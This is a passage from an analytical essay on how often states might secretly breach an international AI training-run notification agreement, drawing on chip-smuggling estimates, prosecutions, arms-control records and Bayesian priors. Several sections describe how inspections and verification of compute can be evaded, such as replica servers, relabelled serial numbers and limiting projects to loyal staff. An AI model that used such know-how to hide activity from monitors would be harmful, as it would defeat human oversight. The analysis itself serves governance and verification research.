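That figure covers only the smuggling that somebody noticed. Dividing it by the share of smuggling that gets noticed gives an estimate of the total, much as a similar correction turns formal findings into violations. At Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25%, the total is about 610,000, not far from the 530,000 that its simulation gives for this half of the model. At 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% it would be 190,000.

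The detection rate matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it is mostly a guess. Epoch AI's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The median draws on evidence that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, so even the best available estimate of chip smuggling depends on a somewhat distant reference class.

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass brokers. Its median is 700,000. Epoch AI averages simulated draws from the two models, giving more weight to the first. Averaging lets an error in one model offset an error in the other, which narrows the final interval to 290,000 to 1.6 million. This narrowing would be justified if the errors were independent, but both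 models rely on some of the same press investigations, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

The agreement between different researchers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their estimates are not independent. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, which is well inside Epoch AI's interval. He started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's resale model also takes its ranges for sellers and volumes from CNAS.

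The table shows Epoch AI's estimates as shares. Its estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of about 22 million. The alleged cases equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies that China got roughly 1.2 million from those two sources.

| Estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock | Share of China's computing power |
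|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 3% | 35% |
| High | 1,600,000 | 7% | 57% |

The violation rate depends more on the choice of denominator than on whether the low or high estimate is used. The rate has also been unstable, so a measurement from 2024 would have been badly out of date a year later. Epoch AI's median estimate rises from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the US government tightened the controls in April 2025, which made smuggling more profitable.

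### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

By November 2026 the US government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments described in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The largest case concerns Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan, and outside contractor Ting-Wei Sun. The indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at their direction and posed as the final user. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025.

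The alleged concealment is relevant to any AI agreement that relies on inspectors, because it would have deceived an inspector who only counted boxes and read labels. When the manufacturer's compliance staff came to audit the servers, the defendants had put thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and a broker removed serial-number labels with a hair dryer and stuck them on the replicas.

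Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, including obstruction of justice, and Supermicro stresses that it is not a defendant (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager is a fugitive. The court moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The servers allegedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them, and Taiwan has indicted nine people over shipments of a newer Nvidia chip (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

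Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, was arrested on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million by declaring that they were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers can be sent without a licence. One purchase order covered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, and soon afterwards an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), an FBI official names the Chinese government as the alleged buyer, a claim no court has tested.

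The smaller cases are harder to count consistently:

- Haochun Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling* puts the chips they exported or tried to export at $160 million or more, but Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China.
- Four people who allegedly used a front company called Janford Realtor face charges over "hundreds" of chips, as Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports.
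- Three others allegedly named Thai companies as the purchasers of servers meant for China, according to the Department of Justice.
- In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department has since led a criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the joint statement announces no charges. The company accounts for about 40% of the allegations in Epoch AI's total. Counting only charges would exclude it, which is right for a list of formal findings but possibly wrong for an estimate of chips.

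The number of prosecutions also depends on how hard a government looks for violations. CNAS calculated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double the yearly budget of the Commerce Department bureau for enforcing export controls. According to the joint statement, fines are now up eighteenfold over the Biden years. Most of that rise probably comes from increased enforcement, since smuggling is unlikely to have grown eighteenfold.

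### From a rate per chip to a rate per government

The 3% in the table can't serve as a first guess at how often a state would cheat, because it isn't a rate per state. Suppose 1,000 exporters send out 20 million chips in 50,000 shipments, and ten of them smuggle 600,000 chips in 500 shipments. The violation rate is then 1% per exporter, 1% per shipment and 3% per chip. These rates would be the same whether the ten were independent traders with no government involvement or fronts for one ministry that ran the whole scheme.

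Using the per-chip rate to judge whether a country cheats makes matters worse. If each chip had an independent 3% chance of being smuggled, the chance of at least one smuggled chip in a hundred would be 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. In a million, it would be practically certain. Every large importer would look like a cheat and many small ones would look honest, purely because of how much they buy. A count of smuggled chips doesn't show how likely it is that a government ordered the smuggling or knowingly let it happen.

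The American chip controls bind exporters. Selling the restricted chips inside China is legal, as Epoch AI points out, and the Chinese government never agreed to keep them out. China's violation rate under the controls is therefore undefined. If the smuggling record measures any government's performance, it measures how well the United States controls its own exporters, since several of the defendants are Americans who allegedly broke their own government's rules.

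### Does smuggling predict cheating on a treaty?

Violations of unilateral export controls don't show that China would break an AI agreement it had consented to. Exporters and buyers never consented to the controls, which the United States imposed for its own advantage while giving China nothing in return. Many people in Washington would still find the inference natural. CNAS opens its case with China's long history of smuggling American technology, and an official who reads this may well conclude that China would treat an AI agreement the same way.

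I think the reply is mostly right about motive.

Traders smuggle chips because the ban lets them charge up to twice the manufacturer's price. The notification agreement would not ban chips, so no one would break it for that profit. A state would instead break it to keep a training run secret.

By Bayes' rule, the smuggling should only slightly raise the probability that China's government would hide training runs. Suppose smuggling on this scale had a 95% chance of occurring if the government would hide them and an 85% chance if it would not, because the profits attract smugglers either way. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises a prior of 10% to 11%. The evidence would be stronger if the FBI's claim about Lui's buyer proved true, since a government that buys through smugglers is willing to procure covertly. But a government that keeps its treaties might also buy chips a rival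 refuses to sell it. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the 10% prior to about 14%.

The smuggling record is still relevant to means, though, which the reply doesn't cover. China has brokers, front companies and a stock of chips that appear in no reliable inventory, all of which would make a hidden cluster easier to build. The analyst should therefore lower the estimated probability of detection. If it falls from 40% to 20%, a year without findings reduces a 10% prior to about 8% instead of 6%. Using the same evidence to raise the prior as well would count it twice.

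A state can also violate an agreement it consented to, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. The evidence for that risk comes from the history of treaties, and chip smuggling adds almost nothing to it.

### What a stock of unaccounted chips can show

An analyst can also approach the problem from the other end, by asking how many chips are left over for a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's data to do this. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. (The total is so close to the 22 million implied above that these "chips" are probably H100-equivalents.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The reasoning is then a subtraction:

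largest possible hidden cluster ≤ chips produced − chips accounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the 4.5 million chips. That would leave about a million untraced, so any hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips.

That ceiling is too high to rule out a violation. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. A million of them running at 40% of that speed would take about a month to complete 10^27 operations, which matches the highest training limits in the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Ten thousand chips would take the same time to reach 10^25, the limit in one of the stricter proposals.

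The ceiling also depends on what "accounted for" means, since a chip's owner can be known when its location and use are not. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, in a project that looked only for large sites. If a chip counts as accounted for only when its building is known, about 17 million are unaccounted for. For example, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 had a known owner but no known location. The replica servers in the Supermicro case are another reason to doubt an inventory that nobody has tested.

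None of this is evidence that a hidden cluster exists. A gap of a million chips would appear anyway if small firms owned chips that no researcher had looked for, or if the production estimate were 5% too high. Since analysts should expect the gap whether or not anyone is hiding a cluster, its likelihood ratio is close to one. A small gap would be far more informative, because if inspectors had reliably located all but 5,000 chips, nobody could be running a hidden cluster of 10,000. Many of the 660,000 smuggled chips are probably also among the million unaccounted for, so adding the two figures would count those chips twice.

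### How AI companies kept their commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric, giving credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. The average score was slightly over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

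Eleven out of sixteen is 69%, but this is not a violation rate, because a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing, as it might for security reasons, would also score zero. The commitment only asks companies to invest in protecting their weights and sets no minimum, so it is hard to say what would violate it. Many of the commitments also apply only to models more powerful than the best available in mid-2023, and some signatories may never have built one.

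At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies made a commitment that is easier to check, which was to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Twenty companies eventually joined. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

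| Test of compliance | Companies that pass | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| White House: any disclosed protection of model weights | 5 of 16 | 69% |
| Seoul: published a framework at all | At least 12 of 20 | Up to 40% |
| Seoul: framework meets half of the 65 criteria | 0 of 12 | 100% |

The last two rows concern the same promise. The companies never agreed to the 65 criteria, so a low score shows that a framework is weak, not necessarily that the company broke its commitment. But counting any published document as compliance would be too generous. xAI met the Paris deadline with a document marked as a draft, and whether a draft counts is open to interpretation. A similar question arose in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Critics said this broke Google's promises, while Google described the release as experimental. Compliance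 with the 2026 White House accord would be even harder to score, because the accord mostly sets out what companies "should" do.

State law has begun to make some of these promises enforceable. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting outside human control. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a passage that OpenAI had written. Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, so an analyst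 should record the watchdog's complaint as an accusation, not a formal finding.

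## Adjusting borrowed rates to the conditions of an AI agreement

A violation rate taken from an older treaty reflects that treaty's parties, weapons and inspectors. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest match for the notification agreement because they too bound two rival powers. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile each put Moscow in violation for about a decade, or roughly 20 of 208 party-years in total, a rate of about 10%. This count excludes Russia's refusal of inspections, because that was done openly and the analyst is looking for a state that hides a training run. It also excludes any violations that remain undiscovered. The adjustments here start from this 10% rate.

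A difference between agreements can change how often states cheat, how often monitors catch them, or both. Suppose weaker monitoring lowers the probability of detecting a violation from 40% to 20% and leads more states to cheat, so that violations rise from 10% to 15% of party-years. Correct findings then fall from 4% to 3% of party-years, which makes the record look better even though compliance has worsened. An analyst therefore has to say which of the two rates an adjustment applies to. The multipliers below apply to the violation rate.

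### Easy promises and hard ones

In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They wrote that breaches are "not necessarily, perhaps not even usually, the result of deliberate defiance". More often, they argued, the text is ambiguous, or a government lacks the capacity to do what it promised or can't keep up with social and economic changes. They favoured better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

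Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, quote this view to attack it. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

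Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Several famous treaties were shallow. The SALT I interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level, and SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The INF Treaty and START I were much deeper, and START I cut warheads by about 40%. But the Soviet Union was changing or collapsing at the time, and nobody knows how many weapons Moscow would have kept without the treaties.

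Deeper agreements are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, Downs and colleagues find that two periods of retaliation are enough to enforce a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%. An AI agreement could be even harder to enforce this way, because a government that expects a decisive lead from one secret training run has less to fear from later retaliation.

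They also dispute that breaches are mostly innocent. Their main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and so did an Italian cruiser. It is hard to blame these breaches on ambiguity or a lack of capacity. Two of their other examples are weaker. The battleship *Yamato* was far heavier than announced, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty had expired. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons each, above the 33,000-ton limit, but the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, so that case fits the Chayes account fairly well.

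Under the notification agreement, the Chayes account would probably explain most late declarations and many disputes over whose run it was when several firms shared the work, but it does little to explain hidden clusters. The 10% starting rate already excludes innocent breaches, so an analyst who uses it should not lower it again on the ground that most breaches are innocent.

### How much selection explains

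Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the selection argument on a monetary commitment, for which the data are far better than for arms control. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty agree not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

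Much of the improvement came before countries signed, with the share of eventual signers that had restrictions falling from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. The IMF caused some of this, because it usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. After correcting statistically for motives that can't be observed directly, von Stein concludes that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

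Beth Simmons, whose earlier study had found a large effect, replied with Hopkins in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005). They accept that selection happens but argue that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and restrain the ones that join. A government might remove its restrictions before signing because it plans to sign, and the treaty would then be partly responsible for that improvement. They also trace most of the gap between the two studies to technical choices, such as how each handles the time since a country last imposed restrictions. With those choices held fixed, allowing for selection reduces the treaty's effect from 13.7 to 9.8 percentage points in the first year after a restriction, and from 16.4 to 12.9 in the second.

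Selection therefore explains between 20% and 30% of the effect by their estimate, and between 31% and 95% by von Stein's. The reply makes a persuasive case that her figures mix several things together, but its own estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval around the 12.9 runs from below zero to 28.5. Nobody knows how well a finding about currency rules carries over to weapons, where there are no IMF staff to decide when a state is ready to join.

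An analyst who only wants to predict violations can leave part of this dispute unsettled. If states will sign the new agreement for the same reasons as the old ones, and it asks as little of them, the old rate carries over whatever the reason for their compliance. The trouble starts when the new agreement asks for more. Suppose 80% of past party-years fell under shallow treaties with a violation rate of 1%, and 20% under deep treaties with a rate of 10%. The average is

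0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

An analyst who applies 2.8% to another deep treaty is too low by a factor of about 3.6.

The notification agreement has no cap, so it requires less restraint than a limit on the size of training runs would. It does take away secrecy, which matters more to governments that value surprise. Each state would also have to pass laws binding its own laboratories and cloud providers, which gives a government that plans to cheat some reason not to join. But the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then expanded its programme, so a signature is only modest evidence of good faith. The Washington–Moscow treaties included both some that required little restraint and some that required a lot, so multiplying the borrowed rate by between 1 and 2 seems reasonable for the notification agreement. A strict cap on training would call for a higher multiplier.

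### Two parties instead of nearly 200

This adjustment can be estimated almost directly from past treaties. About 1% of party-years under the NPT included a weapons programme, while 10% of those under the Washington–Moscow treaties included a hidden violation. An analyst who starts from the NPT average should therefore multiply it by about ten, because it mostly describes states without the means or the motive to cheat. The Washington–Moscow rate needs no adjustment, since it already describes two rivals. The direction of the adjustment is well supported, but its size is based on seven programmes under the NPT and two violations under the Washington–Moscow treaties.

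An agreement between only two parties may also be easier to monitor. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's data, Leklem and Maheshwari find ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The notification agreement could include similar clauses, such as a ban on disguising data centres. The starting rate already reflects treaties with such clauses, so including them would not justify reducing it further.

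### Civilian computing as cover

A limit on a technology is harder to monitor when outsiders cannot tell military from civilian use. It is also harder to monitor when the technology is widely used across the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors would learn about much more than the treaty covers.

Rockets show the effect of the first property. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, in large part because Soviet space rockets and missiles shared boosters and launch sites, and the Soviet Union rejected the inspections the United States wanted. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos and space rockets stood on open pads, so the two sides could limit missiles without inspectors. Satellites became harder to control over time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s satellites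 served both conventional forces and commerce. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

It is hard to tell from outside whether nuclear technology is for civilian or military use, but the technology is fairly isolated, so governments could let inspectors into power stations without exposing their armed forces. AI is also hard to classify from outside, and it is not isolated in this way. Leklem and Maheshwari contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train medical models or cyberweapons. The contrast holds for most of what chemical inspectors look for, though not for chlorine, which also has civilian uses.

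These cases mainly show when states fail to reach an agreement, and are much weaker evidence about cheating after one is in force. The closest thing to a test is a single treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers a technology with both problems and has no inspectors. The Soviet Union violated it from the start.

A limit on computation also avoids part of the difficulty, because a run above the threshold must be declared whether it produces a medical model or a weapon. Monitors need not judge its purpose, but they still have to distinguish a large training run from a data centre serving ordinary customers. A multiplier of 1 to 1.5 allows for the possibility that such ordinary use could hide a training run.

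The wide use of computing also gives honest states a reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq, which no longer had weapons to hide, obstructed intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared revealing how weak its forces were. A refusal to open a data centre would therefore be weak evidence of cheating, like Iran's refusals, and it belongs in the likelihood ratio rather than the prior.

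### Rules that age and firms that act alone

According to Leklem and Maheshwari, the chemical weapons treaty's inspection procedures date from 1997 and largely still work, while AI changes on a cycle of 6 to 24 months. Outdated rules lead to more disputes about what they mean, and so to more breaches of the kind that the Chayes account describes. Their effect on deliberate cheating is harder to predict. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a training run that started at four times the threshold would no longer exceed it after two years, so a state could wait and train the model lawfully. If the parties lowered the threshold to keep up, more runs would have to be declared and the temptation to cheat would return. No arms treaty has regulated anything that changed this fast, so there is little evidence, and the multiplier could be above or below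 one, perhaps between 0.7 and 1.5.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but companies lead the development of AI. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) take this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Missile treaties offer almost no record of companies breaking the rules without their government's knowledge, so the rate of such breaches needs a separate estimate.

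Firms could raise or lower the rate of deliberate violations. A government can use a company as a front and deny knowledge of what it did, but it then depends on people outside the armed forces, who may talk. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of researchers who matter for advanced AI at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for monitors to interview many of them. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. However, the Soviet biological programme had a staff of similar size and still hid its scale until one of them defected. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either direction, and the range of 0.8 to 1.5 is a guess.

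### Visible data centres and copied software

According to Scher, chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research that leave much of a physical trace. Software leaves hardly any, and a copy of an AI system is easy to duplicate. Small experiments are almost as hard to find. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements behind two large language models, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100 chips' worth of computing power for about half of the improvements. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

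These facts would suggest a great deal of undetected cheating under a ban on research, but they suggest less under the notification agreement. It covers only very large runs, and the risk of exposure should deter some violations. Governments can also gain a capability by copying instead of training. A state that steals a rival's model may break many laws, but it has not trained anything above the threshold and has less reason to hide a run of its own. The physical facts are well established, but the claim that they reduce cheating is an inference, and the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation even though it was large and visible. A multiplier of 0.5 to 1 reflects both the expected reduction in cheating and the doubt about it.

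### Verification that nobody has tested

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check how a state uses large numbers of chips:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
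- ordinary intelligence work

Each of the six methods could in principle verify compliance by itself. But the first three need substantial research before they can withstand a state that tries to evade them. The other three could start with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work.

Combining methods could greatly improve detection. If each of the six methods had a 30% chance of catching a hidden run and they failed independently, together they would have a 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%, chance of catching it. The three that rely on people would have a 66% chance. If each method had only a 10% chance, the totals would be 47% and 27%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a state that restricts a project to a few loyal employees defeats both whistleblower schemes and interviews.

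Staffing is another weakness. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by Leklem and Maheshwari's figures, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate already loses expertise because it limits employees to seven years. An AI inspectorate would probably lose people to the companies it inspects sooner than that.

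Weak monitoring leads to more cheating only if it changes what a government expects to gain. Coe and Vaynman model this for an agreement without inspections. A state complies if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal compared with its collapse, G is the gain from cheating successfully compared with being caught, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the weight on the future. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what they can expect to gain.

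If λ is 10%, S is 10, k is 0.5 and δ is close to one, a 17% chance of detection is enough to deter a state from cheating when G is 30, but 50% is needed when G is 60. Doubling the prize therefore triples the required chance of detection. If detection fell from 60% to 40%, the state with the smaller prize would still comply, but the other would cheat. In the model, the rival also learns of successful cheating at once. A secretly trained AI model might stay secret, so an AI agreement would require a higher chance of detection.

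An analyst cannot observe G, so the range for this adjustment has to be wide. The direction is clearer than for most of the other adjustments, and a range of 1 to 3 seems defensible until somebody tests the methods against a team trying to hide a run.

### A category error, or a familiar problem?

Some critics think no multiplier can make the comparison with arms control valid. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing the phrase.) They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, that the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see, and that states really compete over chips, factories, talent and electricity.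 They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, and they describe Russia's compliance record as extremely poor.

This objection is strong against rules about how a state uses its models, such as the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, but weaker against a rule about large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time is not suited to inspections or ceilings, yet they also want strict export controls on chips, including chips already in use abroad and access through the cloud. To enforce such controls, governments would have to track chips and what customers do with them. Moscow committed several serious violations, but they fall well short of showing that it usually cheated.

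Baker's 2023 review of nuclear verification is more hopeful. It argues that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips could fall to levels that nuclear arms control has managed before. But Baker's later work with Kulp shows that much of the equipment has yet to be built or stress-tested, so an analyst judging an agreement in 2026 should be more pessimistic than the review alone would suggest. If the preparations succeed, the analyst should lower the multiplier for untested verification.

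### The adjustments for the notification agreement

The multipliers in the table apply to the odds that a state is deliberately hiding a run above the threshold, starting from the Washington–Moscow rate of 10%. All of them are judgements and none comes from a dataset, so a panel of experts might well choose different numbers.

| Difference | Direction | Low (judgement) | High (judgement) | Reason |
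|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two decisive parties | None | 1 | 1 | The starting rate already describes two rivals |
| Greater restraint | Up | 1 | 2 | Losing secrecy may cost more than many older limits did |
| Civilian uses | Up | 1 | 1.5 | Ordinary data centres provide cover |
| Rules that age | Either | 0.7 | 1.5 | States may wait and train lawfully, or face tighter thresholds |
| Private firms | Either | 0.8 | 1.5 | Employees may talk, but a firm can serve as a front |
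| Visible sites, copyable software | Down | 0.5 | 1 | Large runs are hard to hide, and copying is an alternative |
| Untested verification | Up | 1 | 3 | A lower risk of detection makes cheating more attractive |

Multiplying odds rather than probabilities keeps the answer below 100%. The high multipliers have a product of about 20, and multiplying the 10% by that directly would give a probability above 200%. Converted to odds, the 10% is 0.11, which the high multipliers raise to 2.25, or a probability of 69%. The low multipliers have a product of 0.28, which gives 3%. Together, the six ranges that vary span a factor of 72, although none looks extravagant on its own and the widest spans a factor of three.

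The factors will rarely all be at their low values or all at their high values. To allow for that, we treat each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, with width w = ln(high / low). The combined width is the square root of the sum of the w² if the errors are independent, and the sum of the w if they are perfectly correlated. The next table shows both cases and one in between, where every pair of factors has a correlation of one half.

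| How the errors are related | Combined multiplier | High divided by low | Resulting prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.96 to 5.9 | 6 | 10% to 40% |
| Correlation of one half | 0.46 to 12 | 27 | 5% to 58% |
| All move together | 0.28 to 20 | 72 | 3% to 69% |

It is hard to defend treating the adjustments for civilian cover, visible sites and untested verification as independent. All three depend on how well monitors can find a hidden run, so an analyst who is too optimistic about one is probably too optimistic about the others. A range of well over tenfold is therefore more realistic than a sixfold one, and even that assumes the starting 10% is exact, although it is based on only two violations.

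The middle of the range has also moved. The central multiplier is about 2.4, which turns 10% into 21%. It is that high mainly because three of the ranges start at 1, so they can only raise the prior. Someone who listed several more reasons for suspicion, each with a modest multiplier, could push the prior past 50% without making any claim that looked unreasonable on its own. Listing reasons for confidence would lower it in the same way.

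Better information about verification would narrow the range most. If trials against a team skilled at concealment showed that the verification multiplier should be 1.5, the range would run from 4% to 53%, and the ratio of the highest multiplier to the lowest would fall from 72 to 24.

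## Estimating a rate when no violation has been observed

The adjusted prior for the notification agreement ranged from about 5% to 58%, and none of it came from the agreement's own record. Suppose the agreement has now been in force for five years with no finding against either party, which gives the analyst ten party-years with no violation. Dividing 0 by 10 gives a rate of zero, which would mean that a violation is impossible, so the analyst needs another way to estimate the rate from this record.

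We assume for now that monitors catch every violation and never accuse a compliant party. We also assume that each party-year has the same chance p of containing a violation, independently of the others.

### Four answers from ten clean party-years

The chance of ten clean party-years in a row is (1 − p)^10. It is 35% if p is 10%, and 11% if p is 20%. Setting it equal to 5% and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%

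This is the exact 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would produce a clean record like this one less than one time in twenty. You don't need a prior opinion about p to calculate the bound, but it doesn't mean that p is probably close to 26%, or even that p has a 95% chance of being below it. Statistical software may give 31% instead. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so with no events its upper end is a 97.5% bound.

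Doctors often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in 1983. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(0.05) / n, or about 3 / n. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction, so the risk is at most about 1.8%. With ten party-years the rule gives 30%, which is noticeably too high. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states the rule only for samples larger than 30.

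Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate instead of a bound. It uses a starting distribution, which describes what the analyst believes about p before seeing any data. (Statisticians also call this a prior, but it concerns the rate, not one state's conduct.) Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The estimate after n clean party-years is then 1 / (n + 2), as if the analyst had already seen one violation and one clean party-year. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 100% and is equivalent to having already seen half a violation and half a clean party-year.

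| Method | Calculation | Result | Assumption about the rate beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/10) | 26% | None |
| Rule of three | 3 / 10 | 30% | None, but needs a larger sample |
| Laplace | 1 / 12 | 8.3% | All rates equally likely |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 / 11 | 4.5% | Very low and very high rates likelier |

The bounds are much higher than the estimates because they give the highest rate that the record does not rule out, while Laplace and Jeffreys give an average over all possible rates. Laplace and Jeffreys differ from each other because, with no observed violations, the numerator of each estimate comes entirely from its starting distribution. More years without an observed violation shrink both estimates, but Laplace's is still nearly twice Jeffreys's after a thousand party-years.

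Neither starting distribution is neutral. Before the agreement began, Laplace's implied a 91% chance of at least one violation in the first ten party-years, and Jeffreys' implied 82%. Few analysts would have thought a violation that likely. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object that such distributions put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is usually absurd for a rare event. They recommend a starting distribution that reflects what people know.

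### Which number belongs in Bayes' rule

A cautious analyst might take the 26% upper bound as the prior for next year. The suspicious building's likelihood ratio of 10 would then give a posterior of 78%, compared with 48% from Laplace's 8.3% and 32% from the Jeffreys estimate. Using the upper bound could lead a minister to accuse a compliant state, though it seems prudent to one who fears cheating.

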